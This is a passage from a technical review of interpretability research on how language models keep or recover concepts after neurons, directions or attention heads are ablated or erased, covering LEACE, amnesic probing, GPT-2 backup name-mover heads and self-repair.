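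So the model uses these neurons in at least some contexts. But the ten worst cases per neuron, with no average and no comparison with random neurons, can't show how much of the model's geographic knowledge depended on them. The first neuron may also track climate, which varies with latitude, rather than latitude itself. The appendix compares one neuron for time with random neurons. Fixing the time neuron's activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report fitting a new coordinate probe after any of these ablations, so it remains unknown how much removing one neuron changes what a probe can read.

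### What a name's embedding already contains

A transformer first looks up a fixed vector, the embedding, for each token. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the coordinate result needs more than this lookup. He used static word vectors, which a program computes once from which words tend to occur near each other. "Damascus" has the same vector in every sentence, and no network processes the sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of probe to the same places.

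The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the set. The table compares several representations on the 5,984 held-out places for which Barenholtz also had a place-specific vector, learned from the place's Wikipedia article and the links to it. The last column gives a correlation for how well each probe ordered places from south to north within a country.

| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) | Order within country, latitude |
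|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 |
| fastText, average over the words in the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 |

Llama-2 clearly outperforms the static vectors, with a median error less than a third of theirs. But the advantage is hard to interpret from R², because predicting the average position of places in the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The difference between an R² of 0.5 and 0.9 comes mostly from putting more places in the right country. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than predicting the continent's average position.

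The models' own embeddings gave similar results to the static vectors. The average of Llama-2's input embeddings over the tokens of a name predicted latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60. The embeddings of a place name therefore contain its rough location before the first layer, and the layers refine it.

This affects what a probe can show after an ablation. Suppose a researcher prunes a model's location neurons, trains a new probe on the damaged model, and finds that the probe still reads locations well. Some of that success may come from the token embedding rather than the layers, because the residual stream carries the embedding from each layer to the next. Even if the pruning of DistilBERT included the token vectors, the published percentages imply that more than half of their coordinates survived. The probe might then be reading a fixed property of the word "Damascus"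 that the model no longer uses.

Barenholtz tested coordinates, not the distinction between places and other words. But vectors with enough information to put many towns on the right continent very likely also separate towns from verbs. A fair comparison would therefore subtract what a probe can read from the embeddings alone, and would include names like "Jordan", which are ambiguous without the rest of the sentence. The embeddings may still matter, because they are part of the trained model. If later layers used them before the ablation and still do, that counts as persistence, but a successful probe doesn't show whether later layers use them.

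Barenholtz also fitted a linear map from the static vectors to Llama-2's activations and subtracted its predictions from the activations. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations but cut the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions changed almost nothing. The information shared by the static vectors and the activations is mostly country membership. When Barenholtz instead subtracted everything that a place's country could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less. Even then, a new probe could partly order places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude.

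A smaller test on the static vectors is perhaps the most relevant to ablation. Barenholtz took the GloVe vectors of 68 country names, found the 20 directions that captured most of their variation, and projected these out of the 300-dimensional vectors of all the places. He then fitted a new probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, compared with 0.032 when the directions came from matched random words. For longitude, it fell by 0.091 from 0.53, compared with 0.055. Removing the country-name directions therefore had a larger effect, but the probe could still read most of the information. A table of word vectors has no later layers to compensate for the loss and no training to repair it, so the information survived because it was never confined to the removed directions.

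### Neurons that serve several concepts

Another problem with pruning by neuron is that the neurons most responsive to one concept often respond to others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in models that classify whole texts in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. By "neuron" they mean a coordinate of a layer's output, as Lo and colleagues apparently do. In a GPT-2 model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they selected the 30% of neurons that responded most to each class. The two sets shared more than 60% of their neurons, whereas two unrelated selections would share about 30%.

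They propose cutting more finely. For each neuron and concept, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's activation on examples of the concept. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation falls within

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

and leave it alone otherwise. If a neuron is usually near 2 for business news and near −1 for sport, this can silence it for business and spare it for sport.

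Haider and colleagues tested whether they could make a model fail on one class of text without making it less accurate on the others. They masked half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of BERT and GPT-2, and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 classes.

| Model | Target class, whole neurons | Other classes, whole neurons | Target class, ranges only | Other classes, ranges only |
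|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, masking ranges of activations did nearly all of the intended damage that masking whole neurons did, and a tenth of the unintended damage. In Llama, masking whole neurons destroyed the model's performance on almost every class, so its failure on the target class is hardly evidence about that class. Masking ranges did less harm there but still a great deal, as one would expect if the concepts overlap. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If another concept has the same spread and a mean one standard deviation away, about 93% of its activations fall inside. The range would spare most of them only if the means differed by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

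BERT lost almost no accuracy when half of the layer's neurons, chosen for their response to the target class, were turned off, but its confidence in the right answer fell by 79 points. The right class usually still ranked first, but by a much smaller margin. The representation therefore seems to be distributed, with enough signal in the remaining neurons for the model to pick the right class.

Haider and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's left-to-right training may make its encodings less redundant than BERT's. Lo and colleagues got the opposite result in their location experiment, where DistilBERT's performance collapsed after pruning and DistilGPT2's fell only a little. However, Lo and colleagues pruned every layer and scored single words, while Haider and colleagues masked one layer and scored whole texts. The contrast between the two model families may therefore reflect these differences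 in method more than differences in how the models store concepts.

### Erasing directions instead of neurons

If a concept lies along a direction, the natural operation is to remove that direction and leave everything perpendicular to it. *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced iterative nullspace projection, does this with a series of probes. *Null It Out* (2020) starts by training a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations $h$. For a yes-or-no concept, the classifier's weights form a single vector $w$, and the method removes the part of every activation that lies along it:

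$$h \rightarrow \left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)h$$

The old classifier now gives the same output for every word. But a new classifier may still detect the concept along other directions, as in Jiang's two-coordinate example. The method therefore trains a new classifier on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The result is a single matrix, the product of all the projections.

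The number of rounds of nullspace projection needed to remove a concept is a poor measure of how widely a model spreads it. Each round removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually doesn't run exactly from one class's average to the other's, so part of the difference remains. Mean projection removes the direction between the two averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of nullspace projection on gender information in word vectors. A single mean projection kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as the 35 rounds did, and it disturbed other relations between words less.

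*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for when this kind of erasure is complete. No linear probe can predict the label $Z$ better than a constant guess if the edited activations $h'$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h', Z) = 0$$

For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share $p$ of the words, this covariance is $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of words with and without the label. So the condition is that places and other words have the same average activation.

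A linear probe fails when the class averages are equal because its score is a weighted sum of activations, so its average score is also the same for both classes. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so spreading scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. A probe that gives every word the average score therefore does at least as well, and that score carries no information about the concept. Among all the linear edits that make the class averages equal, LEACE is the one that moves the activations least. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction, found after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.

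One well-chosen projection can therefore delete the linear information at a given layer about whether a word is a place. The direction it removes usually has some weight on every coordinate, so pruning coordinates can leave much of that information behind. Suppose that the gaps between places and other words are twice as large on the pruned half of a layer's coordinates as on the surviving half, that the coordinates vary independently with equal variance, and that the two classes are 6 standard deviations apart along the best direction. Pruning then removes 80% of the squared distance between the classes but leaves them 2.7 standard deviations apart. The error rate of a new linear probe would rise from about 0.1% to about 9%, so it would still recognise a place about nine times in ten.

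### Entity labels in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model relies on the information that a probe can extract. They removed a linguistic property from BERT's last layer by nullspace projection and measured how well the model could still predict words. One of the properties was the entity label of each word, which marks it as part of a person's name, a place name and so on. Predicting these labels is close to the task that Lo and colleagues trained their models on, although this BERT had never been trained to output them.

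Removing enough directions of any kind would hurt the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does as much harm, the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the model used the property. The table gives accuracies in percent for the version of the test in which BERT sees the word it has to predict.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | After erasure | After random removal |
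|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity label | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

When Elazar and colleagues erased entity labels from BERT, its accuracy at predicting a visible word fell by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 points when they removed random directions. When they hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context, erasing the labels lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 48.4%, while removing random directions lowered it to 56.9%. They also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model as extra inputs and trained a new output layer, which raised accuracy with the word visible to 96.1%. An intact model given the same help gained 3 to 4 points over its original 94%, so the labels restored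 nearly all the lost accuracy.

They conclude that BERT uses entity information to predict words, and the controls support that. The result doesn't show the effect of place information alone, however, because the erasure covered 19 labels at once. The effect may not be limited to names either. About 86% of the words have the most common label, presumably the one for words outside any name. If only the predictions of names had got worse, BERT would have had to stop predicting roughly three-quarters of them correctly to produce a drop of 10.9 points over all words. That is possible, but the erasure may also have made BERT worse at predicting the ordinary words around names.

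The start of a phrase is the clearest example of the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. A probe could detect it far better than chance, yet erasing it did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage that erasure did, though six is too few to establish much. The model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and then carried them along to the last one. Similarly, a probe that reads a location from a pruned model could be detecting information the model no longer uses.

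Later work has made the method look less reliable for some properties. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than nullspace projection. For example, erasing detailed parts of speech with nullspace projection left 14.6% word-prediction accuracy, while the random control left 4.9%. The procedure had applied 765 projections to vectors with only 768 coordinates, so little was left to predict words from in either case. Mean projection used 45 projections and left 65.4% accuracy, while its random control left 93.9%. LEACE gave a similar result. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but nullspace projection was too destructive to show it.

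Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest entity labels because the data were unavailable. They also say nullspace projection had given no clear results for entity labels or phrase boundaries. That is accurate for phrase boundaries, but it understates the entity result, where erasure did several times more damage than the random control.

A better reason for caution is that the random control matches only the number of directions removed. Directions that a classifier picks out may carry more of the variation than random ones, so removing them would do more general damage. Barenholtz's control for coordinates would be stricter because it matches the amount of variation removed. Until someone runs that control on the entity result, or repeats the test with LEACE, the result is good evidence that BERT uses the labels but doesn't measure how much it relies on them.

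Erasure tests also have a limit that better erasure can't fix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that erasure tests whether removing information changes behaviour, while activation patching can test whether adding it is enough to produce the behaviour. If a model has two independent ways of recognising places, erasing either one might not change its behaviour, even if it had been using both.

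### What survives a perfect linear erasure

After LEACE, places and non-places have the same average activation, but they can still differ in any other way. Suppose that, along some direction, places sit at either +1 or −1 and all other words sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. A probe that can square its input separates the classes perfectly, and an MLP layer can do much the same. *MANCE* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes recover concepts from such differences in spread after LEACE. Its method removes up to two more directions where the spreads differ most, then applies a separate iterative procedure to whatever nonlinear structure remains.

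Even the guarantee for linear probes covers only the average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples usefully when the group averages are equal. If nine places in ten score 1, the tenth scores −9, and all other words score 0, the averages match, but a randomly chosen place outranks a randomly chosen other word nine times in ten. The paper also distinguishes equal averages over a whole dataset from equal averages within each class of the task. Places might score higher than other words after "in" and lower elsewhere, so that the differences cancel over the dataset. A layer that also detects the word "in" could then recover the concept.

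BERT's later layers recover erased properties. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer, ran the rest of the network with its weights unchanged, and trained a new probe on each later layer. With the words visible, removing broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only about 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal from higher layers. Sometimes a property was more readable in a later layer than in the one they had erased it from.

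This could happen in at least two ways. Later MLPs may convert the nonlinear remainder into a form a linear probe can read. The researchers also left BERT's special marker tokens untouched, so attention heads could have brought some information back from them. Either way, erasing a concept completely at one layer, by the strictest linear standard, doesn't remove it from the model. The concept persisted if the later layers already drew on the same remainder in the intact model, but if those layers began to matter only once the usual signal was gone, they took over. A probe would find the same label in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring what individual components contribute before and after the erasure.

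## Attention heads that take over in GPT-2, and a search for a second animacy circuit

The most thorough measurements of this kind, and the clearest reported case of takeover, come from a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. When researchers removed heads whose function they understood, other heads began performing that function without any retraining.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. It measured success by the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a margin of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave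 the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### The heads that copy Mary's name

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found attention heads for each step. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") bring that information to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their scores.

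To test whether they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in this position, but not which name. The margin fell by only 5%.

They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, found several new ones, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured John, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for the backups, but did not test this. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the model is trained to work with parts missing.

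### Where the lost contribution went

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, so Mary went from about 13 times to about 10 times as probable as John. The study also measured each head's direct contribution, which is how much the vector it adds to the residual stream raises Mary's logit relative to John's.

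| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled. Head 10.6, for example, went from 0.07 to 0.21. But the backups made up only 1.11 of the 2.52 that the model lost. The other 133 heads made up 1.16, because their combined effect switched from favouring John to favouring Mary. These heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the recovery may have come from heads that stopped lowering Mary's score rather than from new heads that raised it.

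Some of the increase could also be a side effect of normalisation. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the output. Removing three large contributions shrinks the vector, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. *Conditional Co-Ablation* controls for this by repeating the ablated runs with the intact model's scaling factors. By the study's own score, which the next part explains, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of it.

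The ablation removed the last step, copying the name, but left the heads that determine which name to copy. Removing the S-inhibition heads instead reduced the margin by 1.31, or about half. So the model compensates well for losing the copying step, but much less well for losing the information it depends on.

### Why a backup can look useless in the intact model

A standard way to find important heads is to ablate them one at a time. This can fail completely for a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves it with a small model in which the strength of the answer is

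$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not, and $a$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. While $q = 1$, the answer has strength 1 whatever $a$ is, so ablating the backup has no effect. The gradient of the answer with respect to $a$ is $1 - q = 0$, so it doesn't reveal the backup either. A head with no connection to the answer also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient. The two kinds of head can be distinguished only when $q = 0$, because the strength of the answer is then $a$.

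The expression multiplies out to $q + a - qa$, which is a logical OR because it equals 1 if either input is 1. Wang and colleagues had described the same problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits and joins their results by an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a researcher who finds one has no obvious reason to look for the other. They therefore proposed that a complete circuit should also respond to further ablations as the full model does. Their own circuit, backups included, failed the hardest version of this test. They found sets of heads whose removal made the margins of the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, out of 3.56.

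*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out which search methods miss inputs to an OR. Most methods start from a normal run, replace one connection at a time with its value from an altered input, and keep the connections whose replacement changes the output. Suppose that $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an OR. In a step-by-step search, replacing $A_1$ doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. With $A_1$ gone, $A_2$ is essential, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes. A method that estimates every effect from gradients in the normal run finds neither, because both gradients are zero.

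The search can also run in the opposite direction, starting from the altered input and restoring one connection at a time. Restoring either $A_1$ or $A_2$ switches the OR on, so this search finds both. It has trouble with an AND, where restoring only one input has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify a connection as part of an OR if only the restoring search finds it. The two searches must be equally strict, or some connections whose effects simply add will be misclassified. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

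### Measuring each head twice

*Conditional Co-Ablation* takes the set of removed heads as given and ranks the remaining heads by the increase in their ablation effects once that set is gone. If $z_M$ is the list of logits that the model produces with the heads in $M$ ablated, $z_0$ the list from the intact model and $S$ the set of name movers, the score of head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

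The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. For each prompt, it takes the variance of the change over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and then averages over the prompts. It doesn't use the correct answer, so it can detect a head whose effect grows in any direction.

An example with one name mover and one backup shows what the increase means. Suppose the intact margin is 3.0. Removing the name mover lowers it to 2.7, removing the backup lowers it to 2.9, and removing both lowers it to 1.6. The separate effects are 0.3 and 0.1, and the joint effect is 1.4. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

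$$1.4 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 1.0$$

The backup's own effect is 0.1 with the name mover present and $2.7 - 1.6 = 1.1$ without it, an increase of exactly 1.0. (Since $\mathcal{E}$ works with squares, a score based on the margin alone would be $1.1^2 - 0.1^2 = 1.2$.)

With several removed heads, the increase is the sum of all the interactions that involve head $u$ and at least one of them. Writing $\delta_u$ for the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u|S}$ for its effect with $S$ removed, and $I$ for an interaction, the formula is

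$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The sum covers groups of every size, and testing heads in pairs can miss interactions in larger groups. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce a margin of 3. Removing one or two of them leaves the margin unchanged, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers it by 3, which is entirely a three-way interaction. Ablating two of the heads first and then testing the third reveals this interaction in one comparison. In GPT-2's circuit, however, testing pairs is nearly enough.

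### How well the score finds the known backups

The study tested the score on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers, including the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The score had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations in the intact model and 0.665 for the best of the gradient methods applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758. However, only four of the eight backups were among the score's top eight heads, and six were among its top 20.

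The backup heads might also emerge after any similar disturbance to the model, so the study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how much it shifted the output. When each of the 16 closest matches was removed instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40. The backups' effects therefore grow in response to the loss of the name movers specifically.

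The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore builds a second list from the intact model alone, of five heads that attend to Mary and copy names but contribute little to the answer. The AUC on that list was 0.983.

This second list also shows that a backup can be detected in the intact model. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements of one head's activation, gradient and ablation effect. In the intact GPT-2, the documented backups already attended to Mary, the right name, about six times as much as other heads did, and ranking heads by that attention alone gave an AUC of 0.96.

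The evidence is weaker for heads other than these eight. The study measured how much each head contributed to recovery after name movers, S-inhibition heads or two other types of head were removed, and compared this with the head's score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.123, and even for name movers it was only 0.20. In eight other models, where nobody has documented the backups, removing the ten top-scoring heads along with the primary heads did more damage than removing ten random heads along with them. A gradient method applied to the intact models did about as well on average.

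### Holding the backups at their old output

A growing ablation effect is compatible with both takeover and persistence. The backup might start writing "Mary" only once the name movers are gone, which would be takeover. Or it might write "Mary" at the same strength throughout, which would be persistence. If later layers need only one copy of the name, removing the name movers would then make the backup necessary without changing what it does. In both cases, either the name movers or the backup is enough to produce "Mary", so ablation alone can't distinguish takeover from persistence.

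A freezing test can show whether the backup heads respond to the removal of the name movers or were doing the same thing all along. The experimenter removes the name movers but holds the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the backups don't respond to the removal, holding them fixed doesn't change the margin. In GPT-2, it lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The table compares this result with the other ablations. Its last four margins come from subtracting the reported losses.

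| Intervention | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Remove the 3 name movers | 2.29 |
| Remove the 8 backups | 2.27 |
| Remove the name movers and freeze the backups | 1.72 |
| Remove all 11 heads | 1.27 |

After the name movers are removed, the backups contribute 1.02 to the margin (2.29 minus 1.27). Of this, 0.57 depends on the backups changing their output, and the remaining 0.45 comes from what they were already writing. By this calculation, which the paper doesn't make, a little over half of the backups' contribution is takeover and the rest is persistence.

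The model's layout supports a mixed result. The eight backup heads are in layers 9 to 11. Removing the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) can't change the output of a backup in layer 9, because heads in the same layer all read the same input and head 10.0 comes later. It can change the output of backups in layer 11, which come after all three.

The table also complicates the label "backup", because removing the eight backups from the intact model does slightly more damage than removing the three name movers. The two groups are about equally important when measured by ablation, and only the direct contributions (2.52 for the name movers against 0.57 for the backups) identify the name movers as the main route.

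With all 11 heads removed, about half of the margin remains and the model still scores the right name higher in 71% of cases, so other heads must be involved. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method, none of them documented backups, lowered the margin by 1.36, more than twice as much as freezing the backups. But freezing a head that normally lowers Mary's score would also count as a loss of repair, because the head would keep lowering the score by its usual amount even when the score was already reduced.

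### Removing the animacy circuit and looking for another

Animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, is a category of meaning, which makes it a closer parallel to "location" than the narrow skill of copying a name. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for an animacy circuit in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and then looked for a backup circuit.

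The researchers used pairs of prompts, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a thing or an event. For each prompt, they subtracted the average logit of about 400 to 450 non-person nouns from the average logit of a similar number of person nouns. A model succeeded on a pair if the result was positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. The models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the researchers studied only the successful pairs.

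To find the circuit, they estimated how much the result would change if each connection between components carried its value from the other prompt in the pair. The estimate averages gradients over steps between the two values. They then kept as few of the top-ranked connections as would recover at least 85% of the difference between the prompts, a quantity known as faithfulness:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

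Here $m$ is the preference for person nouns, and "clean" and "corrupt" are the "inspected" and "flooded" prompts. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the model's full preference for a person on the "inspected" prompt, and one with a faithfulness of 0 gives the same preference as the "flooded" prompt.

The circuits were large, containing 1.7% of all connections in Qwen 3 and 7% to 13% in the other models. They ran mostly through MLPs, from the first layer to the late ones. But a few connections were essential. When Punzo and colleagues ablated just the 20 top-ranked connections in the full model, faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. It stayed at 0.58 or higher when they ablated any of the other sets of 20 that they tried.

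They then deleted the whole circuit and repeated the search on the remaining connections. The best circuit they found in any of the models had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the core of 20, the best circuit reached between 0.02 and 0.06. Neither search found a strong, compact backup.

Punzo and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might use many weak connections instead of a compact set, or show up only with different sentences or a different measure of success. The search method may also miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested a version of it on the intact GPT-2, and that version found the known name-mover backups with an AUC of only 0.58. If the first search misses both inputs to an OR, both remain after the deletion, and the second search may miss them again.

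Ablating the core is better evidence than the second search because it doesn't depend on finding the backup. The ablation left every other connection running, including thousands of weak ones, and later components could still respond. If they had been able to restore the preference for a person, the output would have shown it.

In the GPT-2 experiment the name movers' signal had disappeared, whereas here the 20 animacy connections carried the opposite signal, that of "flooded". The ablated models met the condition for the "inspected" prompt in only 2% to 11% of cases. They now preferred a thing almost as strongly as they would after "flooded", rather than just losing their preference for a person. A backup that responds to a missing signal would not be expected to respond to a wrong one that looks normal, and the wrong signal might outweigh even a backup that kept working. Mean ablation of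 the same connections, with averages taken over both kinds of prompt, would be a fairer test for takeover.

The core may also lie too early in the model for a backup to help. One of its most important connections runs from the token embeddings, which already separate verbs that suit people from verbs that suit things, to the first MLP. Patching this connection gives the first MLP the wrong verb, and the error passes to every component that relies on that MLP. A backup for animacy would need to get information about the verb some other way. Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the first MLP in the name task, where it was the only MLP that GPT-2 needed.

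The circuit also didn't account for all of the models' processing of animacy. Punzo and colleagues ran it alone on new sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by", where the possible answers were names of people and names of places or products. The full models preferred a person in 84% to 94% of cases, but the circuits did so in only 5% to 52%. The models must rely partly on other components for these sentences. Deleting the circuit might remove one use of animacy and leave others intact, but the study doesn't report how the models did on the new sentences after the deletion.

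## Whether compensation starts after the ablation or was already there

When researchers removed GPT-2's name movers and held the backup heads at their old output, the model lost more of its margin than when the backups could respond. This shows that the backups respond to the removal, but not how. A backup might contribute nothing until the name movers are removed. Or its output might always depend on theirs, rising a little whenever theirs falls a little, in which case removing them produces a larger version of a response that happens all the time. Compensation could also occur without any backup, if a later component normally pushes against the answer and pushes less hard once the removed component no longer promotes it.

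### Direct and total effects in a Chinchilla model

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. They measured both for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

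For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect because later layers made up part of the loss. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

To find out which layers responded, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 partly made up for the loss, and almost no other later attention layer changed. They named layer 20's response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Several late MLP layers also changed. In the intact model these layers lower the score of the preferred answer, which the researchers call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Attention layers accounted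 for more of the response when early layers were ablated. After the ablation of layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

In the middle layers, the stronger attention and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This figure doesn't measure how much other parts of the model took over, because it includes layers that only subtracted less from the logit than before.

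Two toy models from the same paper show why the distinction is easy to miss. In both, an early component contributes $x$, which equals the input $u$ when the model is intact, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. In pure erasure, $f = -x$. In pure self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models, at 0 under erasure and at $u$ under self-repair. Halving $x$ would distinguish them, because $f$ would go from $-u$ to $-u/2$ under erasure but from 0 to $u$ under self-repair. An experiment that only removes components completely can't detect this difference.

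The Chinchilla result also counts against Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout produces backups, because DeepMind trained the model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour models that can work without them.

### Several mechanisms on ordinary text

Factual prompts and name puzzles are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text, ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

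$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. After the same head was ablated, the model sometimes recovered almost nothing and sometimes predicted the token better than before.

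Some of this recovery needs no other head or neuron. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. If $S$ is the size by which the model divides the residual stream before the ablation and $S'$ the size afterward, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

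Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and removing the head subtracts $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss without any component responding.

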